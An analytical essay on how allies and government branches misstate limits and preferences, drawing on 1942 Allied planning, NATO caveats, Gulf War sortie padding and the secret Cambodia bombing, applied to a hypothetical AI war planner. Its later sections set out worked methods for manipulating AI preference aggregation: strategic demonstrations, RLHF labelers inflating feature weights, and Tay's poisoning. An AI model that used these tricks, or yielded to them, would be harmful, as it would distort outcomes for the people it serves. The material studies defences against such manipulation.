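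Historians still disagree about whether the result was good. Those who side with Marshall argue that the North African landings drew the Allies into a long Mediterranean campaign and delayed victory by about a year. His prediction about 1943 came true. Allied forces were tied down in Tunisia until May, and the invasion of France had to wait until June 1944. Those who side with the British reply that a landing in France in 1942 would have failed and that the Mediterranean campaign wore Germany down first. Others, including Kent Roberts Greenfield, have argued that the two strategies complemented each other because the Mediterranean fighting laid the foundations for the later invasion.

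Marshall himself said in 1956 that uncertainty about the quality of American troops had limited British agreement to his plans, and that he thought this feeling "fully justified". The first American divisions in Africa had not finished their training, and the British general Harold Alexander said they were not battleworthy. This may also help to explain why the British were reluctant to state all their doubts in April, since it is awkward to tell an ally that its army is not ready, particularly if you need that army.

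The allies may have reached a sound plan despite Churchill's concealment and the American threat, but the misstatement contributed little to it. Roosevelt and Churchill both wanted an operation in 1942, and North Africa was the only large one both would support. If Churchill had voiced his doubts in April, they might have settled on it three months earlier, or the Americans might have shifted their effort to the Pacific.

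### Restrictions on troops in Afghanistan

Some limits that look like bargaining tactics are probably real. The best-known evidence comes from Afghanistan, where NATO took command of the international force in 2003. Some governments let their troops do whatever the NATO commander asked, while others imposed caveats that kept theirs out of offensive operations or out of the more dangerous south and east. Allies taking casualties there suspected these governments of leaving the hard work to them.

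In *Comparing Caveats* (2012), the political scientists Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald examined why some contributing countries placed tighter restrictions on their contingents than others did from 2003 to 2009. Public opinion, the threat a country faced and its military traditions each explained at most part of the pattern. The country's form of government explained more. When one person, such as a president or the leader of a majority party, controlled the deployment, the restrictions depended on that person and were often loose. Coalition governments usually imposed tighter ones.

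The likely reason is that a reluctant party in a coalition government can refuse to approve a deployment unless it is restricted. In Germany, for example, the constitution requires parliament to approve combat deployments, and successive coalition governments sent troops under mandates that kept them mostly in the quieter north. Denmark was an exception. It also had a coalition government, but its parties were more willing to fight, and it sent troops to Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, with few restrictions.

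Caveats depended heavily on who had to agree at home, which counts against treating red lines as bluffs. Every government, coalition or not, had a reason to leave the dangerous work to others, so if caveats had mainly been a way of doing that, they should have depended less on domestic agreement. Governments also kept to many of them for years, even though this somewhat hurt their reputation with their allies. A planner that overrode such a limit because it suspected a bluff might bring down the governing coalition that had agreed to send the troops.

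The study cannot show that domestic politics required every caveat to be as strict as it was. A cabinet that could have persuaded parliament to send troops south might have preferred not to ask. Coalition governments also have the most believable excuse for inventing a limit, so invented limits could show the same pattern as real ones. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what each cabinet would have accepted if its allies had insisted, which an AI war planner would also not know.

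During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, several allied governments could review proposed strikes and refuse some. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who commanded the air campaign, complained to a US Senate committee that October about the allies' influence on targeting. President Jacques Chirac told French television viewers that bridges in Belgrade were still standing because of France. Both statements confirm that allies disagreed over targets and blocked some, but neither suggests that France misstated its limits by refusing strikes it would secretly have accepted.

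### The advantage of tied hands

A real limit can still be useful in bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by losing the power to make concessions. If a parliament has forbidden its government to go beyond a certain point, and the government's partners know this, they must choose between a deal within that limit and no deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea in a 1988 article on "two-level games", in which leaders negotiate abroad and need approval at home. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A smaller win-set can bring a better deal, but it also makes the talks more likely to fail because the two sides' win-sets may not overlap.

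The three allies from the earlier examples show both effects. A, B and C want campaign intensities of 20, 60 and 90, and the planner chooses the point closest to their average, 56.7, that every red line permits. Suppose A's cabinet would accept anything up to 80, but its parliament will accept nothing above 50. The plan moves to 50, so A loses 30 points instead of 36.7, and C loses 40 instead of 33.3. A gains from its parliament's stricter limit without lying. But if C's parliament will accept nothing below 55, no plan satisfies both parliaments, and each ally loses 60.

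Putnam noted that negotiators therefore have a reason to understate what their own side would accept. They can also create a real limit. If A knows how the planner works, its cabinet can ask parliament to pass a law against anything above 40. When A then reports a red line at 40, the report is true, and the plan moves to 40 just as it would have if A had lied. Even a planner that could detect every lie would be open to this, because the manipulation happens before the report. Passing a law is riskier for A than bluffing, because if the talks are about to fail, a cabinet can quietly drop a pretended limit much more easily than it can withdraw a law.

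Pressure at home can also weaken a government's bargaining position. In 1942 Roosevelt felt he had to get American ground troops into action against Germany before the end of the year. Marshall later said that he and his colleagues had failed to understand that the leader of a democracy has to "keep the people entertained". The pressure made having no operation worse for Roosevelt without limiting which operation he could accept, so once the British refused to land in France, he needed something else that they would agree to. A parliament that forbids certain plans strengthens its government's position, whereas voters who demand quick action weaken it, so an ally has reason to advertise its parliament's objections and hide its own impatience.

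In a chapter of *The European Union Decides* (2006), Stefanie Bailer and Gerald Schneider tested whether constraints at home help governments get what they want in European Union lawmaking. The book's data cover 66 proposed laws. For each disputed question, experts placed every government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Bailer and Schneider compared bargaining models that included constraints at home with models that left them out, and found little support for the idea that the constraints helped.

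The result is a reason not to assume that the theory works in practice, but it applies only partly to alliances. The member states could pass many of these laws by majority vote, so they could outvote a government that was unable to compromise, whereas in NATO a single government can hold up a plan. The data on governments' positions also came from experts who knew what the governments had argued for, so if a government had exaggerated throughout the negotiations, the experts might have recorded its exaggerated position as its real one.

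### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that pull allies in opposite directions. One is abandonment, in which an ally leaves or fails to help when it matters. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags a country into a fight over interests it does not fully share. A government can reduce the risk of abandonment by showing strong support for its partner, but this encourages the partner to take risks and makes entrapment more likely. Keeping its distance lowers the risk of entrapment but makes the partner more likely to abandon it.

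A government that fears entrapment has a reason to exaggerate its red lines, while one that fears abandonment has a reason to hide its reservations and sound keener than it is, as Churchill did in April 1942. Britain then needed American troops more than the United States needed any particular plan.

Sounding keener moves the plan away from what a government wants, so it makes sense only if the government is worried enough that its allies will abandon it. Suppose the planner takes an ordinary average, and A reports 50 instead of its real ideal of 20 while B and C are honest. The plan rises from 56.7 to 66.7, and A loses 46.7 points instead of 36.7. Now suppose that if A is honest, there is a chance p that the others abandon it, in which case it loses 60 points. A's expected loss from honesty is then 36.7(1 − p) + 60p, which is more than 46.7 if p is above about 43 percent. If A would lose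 100 points by being abandoned, a 16 percent chance would be enough to make exaggerating worthwhile.

Strategyproof rules do not protect against this, because strategyproofness concerns only what an ally gains or loses through the plan. Under the median rule, A cannot get a better plan by misreporting, but it may still overstate its enthusiasm if the other allies can see its report and might abandon a reluctant partner.

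A planner that looked only for exaggerated demands would miss an ally that hides its doubts, because such an ally agrees to the plan, offers troops and raises only one or two modest concerns. It may reveal its real doubts only when it has to commit ships or soldiers, as Britain did in July 1942. By then the other allies may have based their own preparations on its consent.

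## Do branches and armed services of one government do the same?

Branches and armed services of one government also misreport, but in the documented cases they mostly misstated their actions or needs, whereas Churchill in 1942 hid what he wanted. The closest precedent for gaming an AI war planner comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when the US Marine Corps filled a central flight plan with flights it expected to cancel.

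### Padding the air tasking order

The flight plan was the air tasking order, which ran to more than 300 pages for a single day. The staff of Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the Air Force officer in charge of the air campaign, used it to coordinate the targets, call signs and airspace of all the services, so that aircraft would not collide or fire on one another. Carpenter (1994), in *Joint Operations in the Gulf War*, writes that the Saudi government insisted that every flight over its territory appear in the order. This gave Horner leverage over services that had little practice with such a system.

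The Marines thought the order was too slow. Horner's staff planned each day's flights days ahead, and a Marine colonel quoted in *28 to 31 January*, part of a Marine Corps history, said the order usually arrived after the day it covered had begun.

Lieutenant General Royal Moore, who commanded the Marines' aircraft, explained how he got round this in the 1991 Proceedings interview *Marine Air*. He would list an enormous number of sorties (flights by individual aircraft), with aircraft going up every seven minutes, and then cancel many of them on the day. When a target appeared, he already had an approved flight to send. "I kind of gamed the ATO process," he said, referring to the air tasking order. He said the Navy at first listed only what it meant to fly, but began doing the same as the Marines after a few days.

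Moore still thought the order useful for coordination. He pointed out that no aircraft had collided in mid-air or fought another from its own side. Padding did little harm here, since an empty slot in the airspace endangers nobody. But a planner that used the same list to share out scarce tanker aircraft, or to predict how many bombs would fall on Kuwait, would have made errors.

Moore misstated his intended activity, not his war aims. He openly wanted his aircraft to support Marines on the ground. At a briefing in August 1990 he had said that the first bomb should fall on Iraq only after the first Marine had crossed the line with his bayonet fixed.

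Some Marine planners at Horner's headquarters were less open. According to Carpenter, they kept their plans from the team that chose targets, then late at night gave the clerks who typed up the order their first requests, labeled as "changes". One planner noticed that nobody looked closely at alternate targets, which a pilot attacks if the main target is unavailable. He listed as alternates some targets that headquarters had not approved, then telephoned the air wing and asked it to hit those. Some pilots ignored the main target altogether.

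When David Deptula, an Air Force planner, reported the late changes in February 1991, Horner asked whether Deptula could carry out his plan with Air Force aircraft alone. Deptula said yes, and Horner told him to let the Marines do what they wanted, because he did not want a quarrel between services during a war. Horner could allow this because so many aircraft were available.

Horner also traded with Moore openly. He might offer Moore 75 sorties by A-10s, which were better at destroying tanks, if Moore's aircraft would hit a rail yard or a power line. Carpenter thinks such bargaining should have been unnecessary. But Horner could tell from whether Moore accepted an offer how much Moore wanted that kind of support, which he could not tell from a padded list.

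How much the Marines' independence hurt them is less clear. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, Horner's director of planning, said that the Iraqi divisions facing the Marines had suffered less damage than others because the Marines insisted on attacking them with their own aircraft, which lacked precision weapons. He said the Marines asked for help about a week before the ground war. Glosson had argued with the Marines over these aircraft for months, so he was not neutral. Horner's explanation was that the Marines faced more divisions than their aircraft could handle. If Glosson was right, the harm came from keeping the aircraft back, which the Marines did openly, and not from padding the list.

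### Hiding the bombing of Cambodia

From March 1969 to May 1970, American B-52 bombers secretly attacked North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. The Pentagon's official history, *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973* (Hunt, 2015), records 3,875 sorties and 108,823 tons of bombs. President Richard Nixon ordered the secrecy because he wanted to avoid protests at home and believed that Cambodia's ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, would tolerate the attacks as long as nobody made him comment on them.

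The military kept two sets of records. The American commander in Vietnam, General Creighton Abrams, asked Washington through a private channel for permission to bomb a target in Cambodia, and at the same time made a routine request to bomb one in South Vietnam. Washington approved both. A radar station on the ground guided the bombers past the South Vietnamese target, and they dropped their bombs in Cambodia.

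Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crews. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought him the real targets in a plain envelope, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). After the mission, Knight burned every paper that showed those targets, and the official report gave coordinates in South Vietnam instead.

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had a handful of legislators briefed, and Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, told key members of four committees. The rest of Congress did not know. In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations in Cambodia and received a report that mentioned no B-52 attacks before May 1970. The truth came out that July because Knight, who had left the Air Force, had written to a senator.

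The officials involved denied any deceit. General Earle Wheeler, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), said that nobody had intended to deceive, since the key people in the chain of command knew the facts. Laird said that he had approved a separate reporting procedure but no falsification. TIME's *The World* then reported on a memorandum of November 1969, bearing Laird's initials, in which Wheeler recommended bombing other targets as cover, to provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries". According to Hunt, the Pentagon said that Congress had received wrong figures inadvertently, because the staff who compiled them did not know about the second set of records.

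That last explanation may be true of the staff, and it matters for an AI war planner. The planner could check a government's reports against its military records, but in this case officials had falsified the records. A planner using the ordinary database would have counted 3,875 attacks on South Vietnam, and every clerk who vouched for the figures would have believed them.

Nixon also misled members of his cabinet. On 16 March 1969 he met Laird, Wheeler and the secretary of state, William Rogers, to discuss whether to bomb, although he had already given the order. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes Kissinger's recollection that Nixon felt he had to pretend the question was open, and that he let Laird and Wheeler persuade him to do what he had already decided to do.

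Laird had supported the bombing but wanted it to be public, because he thought he could justify it to Congress. If he was right, Nixon gained little at home by hiding it. But Nixon expected Sihanouk to protest if the bombing became public, and he could hardly tell all of Congress without the news getting out.

### Estimates and lists of options

Advisers can also influence a decision without hiding anything, through the options they list and their estimates of what each would require. According to Hunt's history, for example, Nixon told Laird on 25 March 1970 to prepare plans for ground attacks on the bases in Cambodia. Laird liked the idea but did not want American troops to cross the border. When he passed the order to Wheeler, he described it as a request for a contingency plan, for use if the Communists attacked Cambodia's capital. He asked for three options (South Vietnamese troops alone,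 a joint attack, or American troops alone) and gave top priority to the first.

Abrams sent back a plan for a joint attack and another for the South Vietnamese alone. He thought the joint attack would work better and kill fewer civilians, though more American and South Vietnamese soldiers would die. On 31 March Laird told Nixon that the military believed the South Vietnamese could carry out large attacks on certain bases on their own. Kissinger, who was on holiday, later wrote of this, "I don't believe it". He had his own source in the ambassador in Saigon, who sent him a private message in April that Laird never saw. On 1 May American and South Vietnamese troops attacked together.

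Laird may have been steering the president, but a careful defence secretary with no hidden purpose could have done all this. The United States was withdrawing from Vietnam and wanted the South Vietnamese to fight for themselves. Laird's questions about how many troops a plan needed and what it would cost were also reasonable.

A list of options can also leave out the real question. In April 1973 Kissinger wanted to bomb North Vietnam's supply routes again and feared that Nixon would hesitate. The Pentagon had a plan that concentrated on Laos, and Kissinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to prepare a contrasting one that concentrated on South Vietnam. Nixon chose neither plan. Although their targets differed, both called for 80 B-52 sorties and 400 sorties by smaller aircraft every day for four days, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *No Peace in Indochina*.

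An AI war planner could draw up its own options, so advisers would have less control over the list. It would still depend on them for estimates, such as how many troops a task requires, and in these estimates professional caution looks much like exaggeration. Suppose an officer thinks a campaign could need from 20,000 to 60,000 troops, with every number equally likely, and that each missing soldier does four times as much harm as each surplus one. The best request is then 52,000 troops, which has an 80 percent chance of being enough.

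An officer who privately expected to need 40,000 but wanted a bigger army might also ask for 52,000. So might one who hoped to scare the government out of the campaign. If the planner suspected padding and sent 40,000, but the officer had been honest, the force would be too small half the time.

### Why a veto threat can be only partly believable

Legislatures and presidents also draw red lines, by threatening to block a bill or refuse money. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) sets out the standard model. Congress proposes a bill, and the president either accepts it or vetoes it and keeps the existing law. Only the president knows which bills he prefers to the existing law, while Congress knows how likely each possibility is. Before Congress proposes a bill, the president can say whatever he likes without penalty.

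In Matthews's model, the president's talk sometimes has no effect, but when it matters, it can lead to only two bills. Congress proposes the bill it wants if he signals that he will accept it, and a compromise if he threatens a veto.

The same logic applies if a planner drafts a campaign for the executive and hears that "the legislature will not fund this". Suppose the executive wants to spend $100 billion and values every dollar up to that amount equally. The legislature may be one of four equally likely kinds. Each kind has an ideal amount and dislikes each dollar above it as much as each dollar below it, so it will accept up to twice its ideal rather than spend nothing.

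| Kind of legislature | Ideal ($ billion) | Most it would accept | What it says | What the planner requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 90 | 180 | "We will fund it" | 100 | Accepts |
| Thrifty | 55 | 110 | "We will not fund this" | 60 | Accepts |
| Reluctant | 30 | 60 | "We will not fund this" | 60 | Accepts |
| Opposed | 0 | 0 | "We will not fund this" | 60 | Refuses |

If the planner received no message, it would request 100. Half of the possible legislatures would accept, so the request would bring in 50 on average, compared with 45 for a request of 60. A threat indicates that the legislature is not keen. After a threat, a request for 100 would succeed one time in three and bring in 33 on average, while a request for 60 would succeed two times in three and bring in 40. The planner therefore lowers its request to 60.

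The thrifty legislature is bluffing, because it would have paid the full 100. The bluff works because the reluctant legislature makes the same threat and means it. Talking still helps the executive, raising its average from 50 to 55 and cutting the risk of a refusal from one half to one quarter. As Matthews notes, the legislature only ever vetoes the compromise. The planner makes the full request only when it is sure the request will succeed.

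A more precise threat would not be believable. Suppose a mild threat led to a request for 80 and a severe one to a request for 60. Only a legislature with an ideal above 70 would choose the mild threat, and any such legislature would accept 100 if it had to. The planner would therefore respond to the mild threat by requesting 100, so no legislature that wanted a reduction would use it. In the Crawford–Sobel model, several vague messages can remain credible, but here only two can.

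A threat wins a concession only if enough of the legislatures that make it are sincere. With a compromise at 60, at least 40 percent of the legislatures that would pay something must have a true limit of 60. If the limit were 30, the figure would be 70 percent, because the planner would be giving up more. There must also be some chance that the legislature is keen, because otherwise every kind of legislature would threaten and the planner would learn nothing from the threat.

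Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, compared the model with 443 American bills from 1945 to 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress then met all of the president's objections on 10 of the threatened bills, some on 63 and none on 33. The researchers included every vetoed bill of any importance but only a sample of the signed ones, so these figures do not show how often threats usually work. After correcting for this, they estimated that 53 percent of veto threats ended with the president getting part of what he asked for and signing the bill.

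Some of those presidents were probably bluffing, but others may have objected to a bill as a whole and found it tolerable once Congress removed the worst part. All 33 bills on which Congress conceded nothing ended in a veto, so the sample contains no bluff that Congress called. Bluffs may still have been common, because a successful bluff looks the same as a real limit.

### When someone else reports the legislature's limit

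A planner might hear about the legislature's limits from someone other than the legislature. In March 1973 the new secretary of defence, Elliot Richardson, had doubts about resuming the bombing of North Vietnam's supply routes. At a breakfast with Kissinger, he passed on a warning from George Mahon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, that Congress would not support the existing military aid programme for South Vietnam's and Laos's forces once American troops had left. The warning suited Richardson's argument, though nothing suggests that he misquoted Mahon.

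Congress kept funding the programme, but at a much lower level. Nixon had asked for $2.1 billion for the next financial year and later reduced the request to $1.6 billion. In December Congress approved $900 million in new money. The following spring the Pentagon asked for permission to spend another $474 million, and the House refused by 177 votes to 154. The Senate then rejected a smaller accounting change by 43 to 38. In 1973 a planner would have predicted no funding if it took "will not support" literally, and about twice what Congress provided if it treated the phrase as a bluff.

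The Senate vote would have gone the other way if three senators had changed sides. "The legislature will not fund this" is therefore often a forecast of how hundreds of people will vote, and the person who makes it can be wrong without lying. Legislators may also be addressing voters more than the executive. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) shows that bargaining in front of an audience whose approval they need affects what negotiators propose and what they accept. Some of the vetoes in Cameron and colleagues' sample seemed to result from bills that Congress had designed to make the president veto something popular.

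### How branches differ from allies

Armed services win or lose a war together and have a common superior. When the Marines or the Navy refused to do something in 1991, Glosson could take the matter to General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded all American forces in the region. NATO's governments have no superior who could settle such a dispute.

A commander who decides alone is close to the dictator in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under whom nobody gains by misstating a preference. But he depends on his subordinates for facts, so they can still gain by misstating those. This may be why the Marines padded a list of flights instead of pretending to have different aims. For an AI war planner that serves a single government, false facts and estimates would probably be a greater risk than invented red lines, at least from the armed services.

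Services also compete for money and missions, which can matter to them as much as the plan does. General Sir Peter de la Billière, who commanded the British forces in the Gulf, worried that the threat of budget cuts might lead the Marines to accept heavier casualties to prove their worth. Partly because he thought them too aggressive, he had the British units due to fight beside them moved to another part of the front. An ally with its own government can insist on such a move. The Marines could not leave the air tasking order and still fly, so they worked around it while remaining under it. But they had their own aircraft, and before the war they had secured an agreement to keep half of their F/A-18 fighters for themselves.

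A legislature can refuse to fund a war, which gives it something like an ally's power to withdraw. In the summer of 1973, Congress threatened to cut off funds for the bombing of Cambodia, which had continued openly since 1970, and Nixon agreed to stop by 15 August unless Congress approved its continuation.

The law also gives each branch of a government ways to find out what another is doing. Congress can subpoena officials and documents, and since November 1973 the War Powers Resolution has required the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. An ally that suspects another of hiding something can ask, complain or spy, but it mostly lacks legal powers like these.

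These powers worked slowly in the Cambodian case. The Senate committee requested records, received a false answer, and learned the truth only after Knight had come forward. In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee considered impeaching Nixon for misleading Congress about the bombing. According to Eisenberg (2026), in *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman*, nobody disputed that he had done so, but every Republican and nine Democrats voted against the charge. Some argued that earlier presidents had done similar things without punishment. The committee did approve a charge that he had defied its subpoenas about the Watergate scandal.

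Voters can remove a government that deceives them only if they find out in time. In November 1972, while the records were still secret, Nixon won re-election in every state but one.

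## What does research on AI systems that combine preferences show?

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied how people might mislead an AI system that serves several of them. Most of this work concerns robots and chatbots, but an AI war planner would have the same underlying problem. Some of the results are theorems that hold for any participants.

### Misleading a robot by example

In an assistance game, a robot helps a person without knowing what they want, and has to infer it from what they do. A single person has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people. The robot tries to maximise the total value to all of them, but each person cares only about their own share, so some may gain by misleading it about what they want.

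In the main version, each person performs a task while the robot watches. The robot records features of each performance, such as how much time the person spends in each part of a grid, and then acts so that its own features match the average across all the performances. To get the behaviour they want, a person multiplies that behaviour's features by the number of people, subtracts the features the others will show, and performs the task in whatever way comes closest to the result.

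The same sum, 3 × 60 − 100, gave B its report of 80 when the planner averaged the allies' reports.

A task with many steps and features takes more arithmetic, but finding the closest possible performance is a least-squares problem, which computers solve quickly even for large tasks. In a small grid world, the researchers' program found the best misleading performance very quickly. But the calculation requires knowing what the others will do.

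Fickinger and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Tay was supposed to learn conversation from Twitter users in 2016, but in less than 24 hours pranksters had it making racist remarks, partly by sending it messages far more extreme than ordinary talk. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because abusive messages there would have hurt their senders.

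### Demonstrations with consequences

Their proposed remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the person who takes them. β measures how much a person cares about the direct result of their own performance, relative to what the robot does afterwards. Suppose there is a single decision, and each option is worth a whole number from 0 to M to each person. A misleading performance then loses the person at least one unit directly, which is weighted by β, and can gain them at most M from what the robot does afterwards. If β is greater than M, nobody can gain by misleading the robot, whatever rule it uses to combine what it learns.

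A smaller β also helps. The researchers show this with an example in which three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. If the other two people vote for your second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to you on average. Voting for your second choice instead makes it win, so you gain by lying if that choice is worth more than 1/3 to you. This is true for one third of all possible sets of values.

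When β is 1, people also receive the value of the option they vote for. Without that addition, someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie, because 0.4 is more than 0.33. With it, voting honestly gives them 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying gives them only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The share of values for which lying can benefit the voter falls from one third to one ninth.

In the averaging example, A might have to fight in its own sector for a time at whatever intensity it reported. For each unit of exaggeration, A would then lose β points in its sector and gain a third of a point in the joint plan, so it would do best to report honestly once β exceeded one third. Other settings require a much larger β. In the grid world, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100.

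For a war planner, β would often be too small, because an exercise or a minor deployment matters far less to a government than the war the planner is about to plan. Past wars mattered more, but evidence from them may be out of date.

Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, their choices may not reveal a good compromise. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. Similarly, a planner that studied campaigns each ally had fought alone would learn what each ally chose but much less about what it would have accepted.

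### How one participant can spoil the result

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare pairs of answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked what happens if those people, called labelers, answer strategically. Their model works like this:

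1. Each labeler gives every feature of an outcome a weight. The outcome's value to the labeler is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights.
2. Each labeler compares a fixed set of pairs. Honest labelers usually pick the outcome they value more, and do so more reliably when the difference is large.
3. The system estimates each labeler's weights from these choices.
4. It then looks for the behaviour that gives the labelers the highest average value.

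A strategic labeler answers as if they had weights other than their own. If the features are war aims and the weights are how much each aim matters to each ally, this setup is the weighted sum of scores with an extra step to estimate those weights.

A single strategic labeler can make the result almost worthless to everyone by overstating the importance of a feature that nobody cares about, including the labeler. Suppose A cares slightly about protecting a port, B and C care about retaking a province, and one of two possible plans would also hold an uninhabited islet.

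| | Province | Port | Islet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What plan 1 achieves (0 to 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| What plan 2 achieves (0 to 10) | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Importance to B, and to C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Real importance to A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Importance that A reports | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If everyone reports honestly, plan 1 scores 100 and plan 2 scores 1. A's false claim about the islet raises plan 2's score to 101, so the planner chooses it. The alliance gives up the province to hold the islet, and A gains only one point.

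The trick works because B and C report only moderate importance. If each ally had to divide exactly 10 points among its aims, B and C would each put all 10 on the province, and plan 1 would win by 200 to 100. But like rescaling scores, this rule doesn't account for how much each ally has at stake.

Choosing the best plan for the worst-off principal doesn't prevent manipulation either, because it gives every principal a reason to appear badly off. In another of their examples, the first labeler values only feature X, with a weight of 1, and the second gives X and Y a weight of one half each. Option 1 provides half a unit of both features, while option 2 provides three quarters of a unit of X and no Y. If both labelers are honest, option 1 wins because it gives each of them 0.5, whereas option 2 gives the second labeler only 0.375. If the first labeler pretends to dislike Y as much as they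 like X, option 1 seems to be worth 0 to them, so option 2 wins and they get 0.75.

### One third of the best result, or one thirty-second

Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that any strategyproof method with k labelers will, in some cases, achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible total value. In the proof, each option has its own feature, so labelers can rank the options in any order. A strategyproof learning method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, which, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, must have a dictator or only two possible winners.

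Suppose one of k principals is a dictator, whose favorite option always wins. The dictator values one option at 1 and a second at just under 1, while everyone else values the first at almost nothing and the second at 1. The first option wins with a total value of about 1, although the second would have produced nearly k. If a rule instead allows only two possible winners, both may be options that nobody values.

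Randomizing doesn't improve the limit. Suppose each of k labelers has a different favourite worth 1, all of them value the same second choice at just under 1, and the other options are worth almost nothing to them. Picking one labeler at random and choosing their favourite then produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce nearly k.

The limit is a third of the best total for three allies and about 3 percent for 32. These are worst cases, and a strategyproof rule could do much better with an actual alliance's preferences. But an alliance would want its planner to find a compromise that everyone likes nearly as much as their own favourite.

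### A separate median for each feature

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions about what the system can do. Their method takes the median of the labelers' weights for each feature separately. In the islet example, the labelers report weights of 10, 0 and 0 for the islet, so the median is 0 and A's trick fails. Because the system can only estimate the weights, it works out a plausible range for each labeler's weights and finds every median that those ranges allow. It then chooses the behaviour whose worst score across these medians is highest.

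The main assumption is that the system can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Under this assumption, it raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if negative. Only the sign of the median affects the result, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

Estimation errors bring back a small incentive to lie, because they can change the sign of a median. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also be informative about every behaviour that a lie might cause, not just the best one.

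Allies can rarely pursue one aim without taking forces from another. Suppose they have enough ships to guard either a strait or a port.

| | Strait | Port |
|---|---|---|
| A's importance | 6 | 7 |
| B's importance | 3 | 5 |
| C's importance | 9 | 5 |
| Median if all are honest | **6** | 5 |
| Median if A reports 0 for the strait | 3 | **5** |

If everyone is honest, the ships guard the strait, although A would rather protect the port. If A claims not to care about the strait, the ships protect the port instead. If there were enough ships for both, the planner would guard both, and A would have no reason to lie. The method is therefore safe when the allies have nothing to trade off, but they also have the least need for a planner in that case.

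### Menus, separate votes and lotteries

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study which rules for combining reported preferences are safe from strategic misreporting, leaving aside how a system estimates preferences. They use the idea of a menu, which also appeared in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each participant its favourite item from a menu determined by the other participants' reports, so no participant can enlarge its own menu.

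Averaging fails this test. If B and C report 60 and 90, A can bring about any plan from 50 to 83.3. Of these, A prefers 50, but an honest report gets it 56.7. With the median, A can bring about any plan from 60 to 90, and an honest report gets it 60, the one it prefers. Before trusting a planner, an alliance could run this test by holding the other reports fixed, entering many different reports for A and checking whether the honest one gets A the plan it likes most. A single failure would prove that the planner can reward lying, but passing many tests would not rule this out.

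One family of strategyproof rules splits the system's future work into separate choices between two options and holds a vote on each. The vote counts only which option each participant prefers, not how strongly, and an extra vote for an option must never hurt it. Participants can't gain by misreporting in the paper's model because the value of each choice doesn't depend on what the system does elsewhere. An alliance might use such a rule for unrelated requests, but not for linked questions such as distance and troop numbers.

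Another safe rule draws a participant at random for each choice and does what that person would do. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can imitate this lottery by giving each answer with the probability that a randomly drawn participant would choose it. They also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools comparisons without recording who made them, comes close to this. If labelers always choose what they prefer and the system later faces the same mix of questions, it has the same effect on average as asking a random labeler each time. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulated make exaggeration worthwhile because they estimate how strongly each labeler feels.

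The researchers calculated how much value such a lottery would lose on four sets of real choices. They expressed the loss as a share of the largest gain over random answers that any system could achieve for the participants.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 26.0% |
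| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% |

The calculation assumes that everyone's choices are honest, so the losses measure what people give up for a rule that leaves them no reason to lie. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. In theory the loss can approach 100 percent, for example when a few people care intensely about something and most mildly prefer the opposite. That pattern did not occur in these datasets, but it could easily occur in an alliance where only one member's cities are within range of the enemy's missiles.

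Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried guaranteeing every participant a minimum value, which resembles respecting red lines. Among the 2,387 people in the Community Alignment data, most of the loss to everyone else came from meeting the guarantee for a small number who needed it. If a planner calculated such guarantees from governments' own reports, a government could gain by claiming that a harmless plan would hurt it.

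### Do language models find profitable lies?

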